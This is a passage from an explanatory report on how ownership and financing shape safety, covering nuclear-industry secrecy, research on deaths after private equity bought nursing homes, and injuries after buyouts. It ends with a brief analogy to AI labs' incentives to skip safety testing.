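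INPO's secrecy also made it harder for Pennsylvania's governor to judge for himself whether the plant was ready to restart. In September 1988 he ordered the company and INPO to release their files, but the company appealed. The state did not get access to the confidential material until an agreement in February 1989, two months before the regulator allowed a restart.

Peach Bottom improved, but unevenly. The regulator had judged its operations unacceptable before the shutdown, and by July 1988 it rated them 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. The rating for engineering support improved from 2 to 1. The rating for security worsened from 2 to 3, and in November 1988 the regulator fined the company $50,000 after guards were found asleep. The operations rating is limited evidence of improvement, because both reactors were shut down throughout the period it covered.

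No US power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. This is consistent with INPO and shared insurance having made the industry safer, but meltdowns are rare, and the regulator also imposed new requirements after 1979. A better test would be whether plants improved faster when a poor INPO rating raised their premiums, but outsiders cannot easily run it because INPO keeps the ratings confidential.

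## Private equity ownership and safety in nursing homes and factories

An owner usually has more power over safety than a lender or an insurer, because it can replace a company's managers and set its budget. Private equity firms, which buy whole companies to resell them, tend to use that power quickly. More patients died after these firms bought American nursing homes, but fewer workers got hurt after they bought companies listed on the stock market.

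### Buying a company with its own debt

In a leveraged buyout, a private equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money, and the company itself owes the debt. The firm usually resells the company within three to seven years, and the firm's managers typically keep 20% of the profit.

The private equity firm Carlyle bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Investors put in the remaining $1.6 billion or so. A 10% rise in the chain's value would have earned them about 40% before interest and fees, and a 10% fall would have lost them as much.

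Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, almost what it had paid for the whole company, and the chain began paying rent on them. A Washington Post investigation found that care got worse after the sale. The chain eventually could not pay its rent and interest, and it entered bankruptcy in 2018.

A buyout can therefore leave a company with new bills for interest, rent and the owner's management fees. It must pay these on time, but it can put off training or repairs. In *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, an article in Canadian Occupational Safety, finance researcher Malcolm Wardlaw says companies short of cash often put paying their debts ahead of things whose value is harder to measure or arrives later. A planned resale could make this worse if the damage won't show until after the sale, but it could help if buyers pay more for a company that runs safely.

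### Twenty more deaths per 1,000 patients

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The paper uses records of 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, who began a short stay between 2005 and 2016. For each patient's first stay, it counts deaths in the home or within 90 days of leaving.

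They first compared the change in each home's death rate after its buyout with the change at other for-profit homes over the same years, adjusting for patients' ages and illnesses. Deaths rose by only 3 per 1,000 patients. But the homes had also started admitting healthier people, with less dementia and depression, which could have hidden some of the harm.

To deal with this, the economists compared patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home with patients who didn't. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and half of these patients went to one less than five miles away. For each patient, the economists calculated how much farther away the nearest private equity home was than the nearest other home. In the half of patients for whom this difference was smaller, 24% went to a private equity home, compared with 4% in the other half. The two halves were almost identical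 in age and illness, so a difference in their death rates probably came from the homes.

This method, which economists call an instrumental variable, gave a much larger increase of 1.95 percentage points. About 180 of every 1,000 patients in the study died within the period, so the estimate implies about 20 more deaths per 1,000, an increase of 11%. The statistical uncertainty is wide, ranging from roughly 6 to 33 extra deaths per 1,000.

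An early version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase in deaths at 10%, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The journal version, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), gives 11%, and a 2023 revision calculated about 22,500 deaths. That total implies about 1.15 million stays at private equity homes, nearly twice the number in the study's main sample, so it depends on the effect being the same for patients outside the sample.

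### Where the money went

After a buyout, nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who provide most of the daily care, worked 2.8% fewer hours per patient. Registered nurses, who have more training, worked about 10% more. Total spending on nurses fell by 2% to 2.5%, while rent rose by about 77%, interest by about 224% and management fees by nearly 6%. The homes' reported net income did not change, but the owners could profit from the fees and from selling the buildings. Medicare's bill for a stay was also 8% higher, as estimated by the distance method.

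The staffing cuts explain only part of the increase in deaths. Using earlier research on nurses and mortality, Gupta and colleagues calculated that the cuts would cause two or three extra deaths per 1,000, about an eighth of the increase. Private equity homes also lengthened very short stays, which brought in money because Medicare covers the full cost of the first 20 days. The increase in deaths came mainly from patients with shorter stays, but the study does not show that the extra days caused those deaths.

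### How far to trust the estimate

Private equity firms preferred larger, urban homes with lower ratings, and some of these might already have been getting worse. The economists tested this by treating each buyout as if it had happened three years earlier, and found no significant rise in deaths. That makes an existing decline unlikely, but it doesn't show what would happen at homes that private equity firms never wanted to buy.

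The distance method also measures the effect on people who go to the closest home, and they may be more vulnerable than other patients. A further calculation suggests 23 extra deaths per 1,000 for the average patient, but it relies on assumptions about how the effect varies between patients.

The gap between 3 and 20 deaths is harder to explain. If healthier admissions had hidden most of the harm, the distance method should also have found larger effects on patients' other problems. Instead, its estimates for pain and mobility were smaller, and the effect on pressure ulcers disappeared. The evidence that deaths rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of extra deaths.

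CBS News reported that the private equity industry objected that other research had found good care at its homes, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gupta and colleagues, whose data end before the pandemic, acknowledge two studies in which private equity homes did as well as or better than others during it. They also cite a study that used a similar distance method and found little evidence of worse care at five chains in Ohio. That study covered long-stay residents and did not examine deaths.

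Other studies support parts of the result:

- Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, followed long-stay residents. After buyouts, they made more emergency visits and had more hospital stays that good routine care might have prevented. Severe pain and pressure ulcers did not change significantly.
- *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity* found that total wages fell by 8% per resident day after private equity invested, although the change in nurses' wages was not statistically significant.
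- Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, examined how local competition changes the effect. An earlier version found that buyouts improved staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little.

None of these directly replicates the mortality result, and there is still little research on the subject. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) searched for studies of private equity in US nursing homes and found only 12 that met its criteria.

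### Fewer injuries after other buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a different pattern at 395 workplaces, including factories, warehouses and stores. The workplaces belonged to 114 public companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. It compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

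Before the buyouts, these workplaces had about 67 injuries a year per 1,000 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 7 to 10 relative to the comparison group, a drop of 11% to 15%. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least through the fourth. The injury rate in factories alone fell by a similar amount, but with fewer workplaces to study, the change was not statistically significant.

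Companies report their own injuries, but underreporting by new owners does not seem to explain the drop, because federal safety inspectors also became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation in surprise visits. Layoffs do not seem to explain it either, because companies cut more jobs at workplaces that were already safer.

Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more data and monitored operations more closely. One former private equity executive said firms sometimes expected earnings to fall for two years while they invested in improvements. These executives had a reason to describe buyouts favorably. But companies whose injury rates fell more were also more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. This suggests that improvements in safety were associated with higher resale prices.

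### More debt, more injuries

By contrast, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers linked rising debt to more injuries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covered 2,251 public companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher.

Badly run companies might have both more debt and more injuries, so the researchers also looked for events that changed companies' cash for outside reasons:

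- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a low tax rate. Injuries fell at companies with such profits.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, injuries rose at companies that had a lot of debt to repay soon.
- As oil prices rose, injuries fell at oil companies' other businesses, which could share the extra cash.

Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covered only 19 oil companies, and the companies in the credit test differed from those in the comparison group. But unrelated events produced the same pattern, so a common cause other than money is less likely.

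Pressure from lenders can have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse when creditors intervened after a company broke a loan covenant. Covenants can therefore make workplaces less safe, even though lenders also use them to demand safety.

Injury rates fell after buyouts of public companies, even though buyouts add a lot of debt. The most likely explanation is that better management outweighed the pressure from debt. Injury rates fell less where debt rose more, as we would expect if this is right, but the finding is only weakly significant.

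### Why patients fared worse than workers

Part of the difference may come from who owned the companies before. The injury study's main sample contained only public companies, and stock-market ownership may be bad for safety. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that coal mines became more dangerous under public companies. Cohn and colleagues found no change in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample was small. The nursing home study compared private equity with for-profit owners of all kinds, so its homes may have had less to gain from a change of owner.

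Owners also pay for workers' injuries in ways that they do not pay for poor care:

| | Nursing home patients | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Can they judge the danger? | Often not, because of illness and because ratings leave out deaths | Partly, because they see the workplace every day |
| Who pays? | Mostly the government, at a fixed daily rate | The employer pays wages and much of the cost of injuries |
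| What does harm cost the owner? | Little, unless patients leave or regulators act | Lost work, fines, insurance premiums, lawsuits and higher wages |

Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that one injury cost a company about $99,000. After a buyout, the average workplace in the later study had 3.3 to 4.5 fewer injuries a year. At $99,000 per injury, that would save roughly $330,000 to $450,000 a year. This estimate is rough, but it shows why an owner who cared only about profit might spend money on safety.

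A nursing home's income depends much less on quality. Medicare paid about $515 a day for each patient, while an extra day of care cost a home about $160 on average. Admissions rose by 3.3% after buyouts even though the homes' ratings fell. The drop in ratings came entirely from homes that earned an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. This evidence is consistent with payment explaining why patients and workers fared differently after buyouts, though neither study tested that directly.

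Private equity buyouts in health care are not always harmful. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* found slightly fewer emergency visits after private equity firms bought doctors' practices, and no significant change in preventable hospital stays. The findings for hospices are more like those for nursing homes. Medicare spends nearly $1,000 more per stay at hospices that private equity firms have bought, and researchers who studied the spending suspected that some admissions were inappropriate (LaPointe 2026, *Medicare spends more on hospices owned by private equity firms, study finds*).

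### Finding out who owns a nursing home

Regulators and families can respond to an owner's record only if they know who the owner is. Healthcare Brew's *As private equity firms buy up nursing homes* (2025) cites an estimate that private equity owned 4.7% of nursing homes in 2020, and a report that the exact number is nearly impossible to know.

A 2010 law required nursing homes to disclose more about their owners. In November 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule to carry it out. The rule makes homes identify private equity companies and real estate investment trusts, according to CMS (2023). Homes must also name landlords, managers and providers of financial services, as Foley & Lardner's *CMS Extends Skilled Nursing Facilities’ Medicare Revalidation Deadline* (2025) explains. Naming them matters because an owner like Carlyle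 can take money out of a home through rent and fees.

CMS then indefinitely suspended the 1 January 2026 reporting deadline, according to PALTmed's *CMS Indefinitely Suspends SNF Revalidation Deadline* (2025). A letter published by the Office of Senator Booker says that just over half of homes were using the new form by February 2026. CMS may still collect the information during routine reviews.

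Disclosure doesn't make a home safer unless someone acts on it. In November 2026 federal regulators gained the power to revoke a provider's right to bill Medicare when its parent company breaks federal rules, according to LaPointe (2026), in *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct*. But the government has also dropped a 2024 rule on minimum staffing. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had projected that the rule would save 13,000 lives a year, according to Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff's *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a report by Democrats who had backed it. States are also acting, most recently Connecticut, according to Vollers (2026), in *After nursing home crises, states target private equity’s role*.

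### When profit protects other people

An owner has a financial reason to prevent harm when the harm would reduce the company's income or resale price. That usually requires someone who can see the danger and make the owner pay for it, such as an employee who demands higher wages, an inspector who issues fines or a customer who can go elsewhere. Even then, a company with heavy debts may lack the cash for safety spending that would eventually pay for itself.

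The pursuit of profit is more likely to harm people when they cannot judge the risk and the company gets paid regardless. An AI lab's customers can often tell when a model writes bad code and switch to a competitor, but they cannot easily tell whether the lab skipped a test of whether the model helps people develop weapons. The victims of an attack may not be customers at all. Unless the law or a contract makes the lab pay for that kind of harm, its investors have much less financial reason to insist on the test. Large fixed bills for computing power could weaken that reason further, as interest payments do after a buyout.
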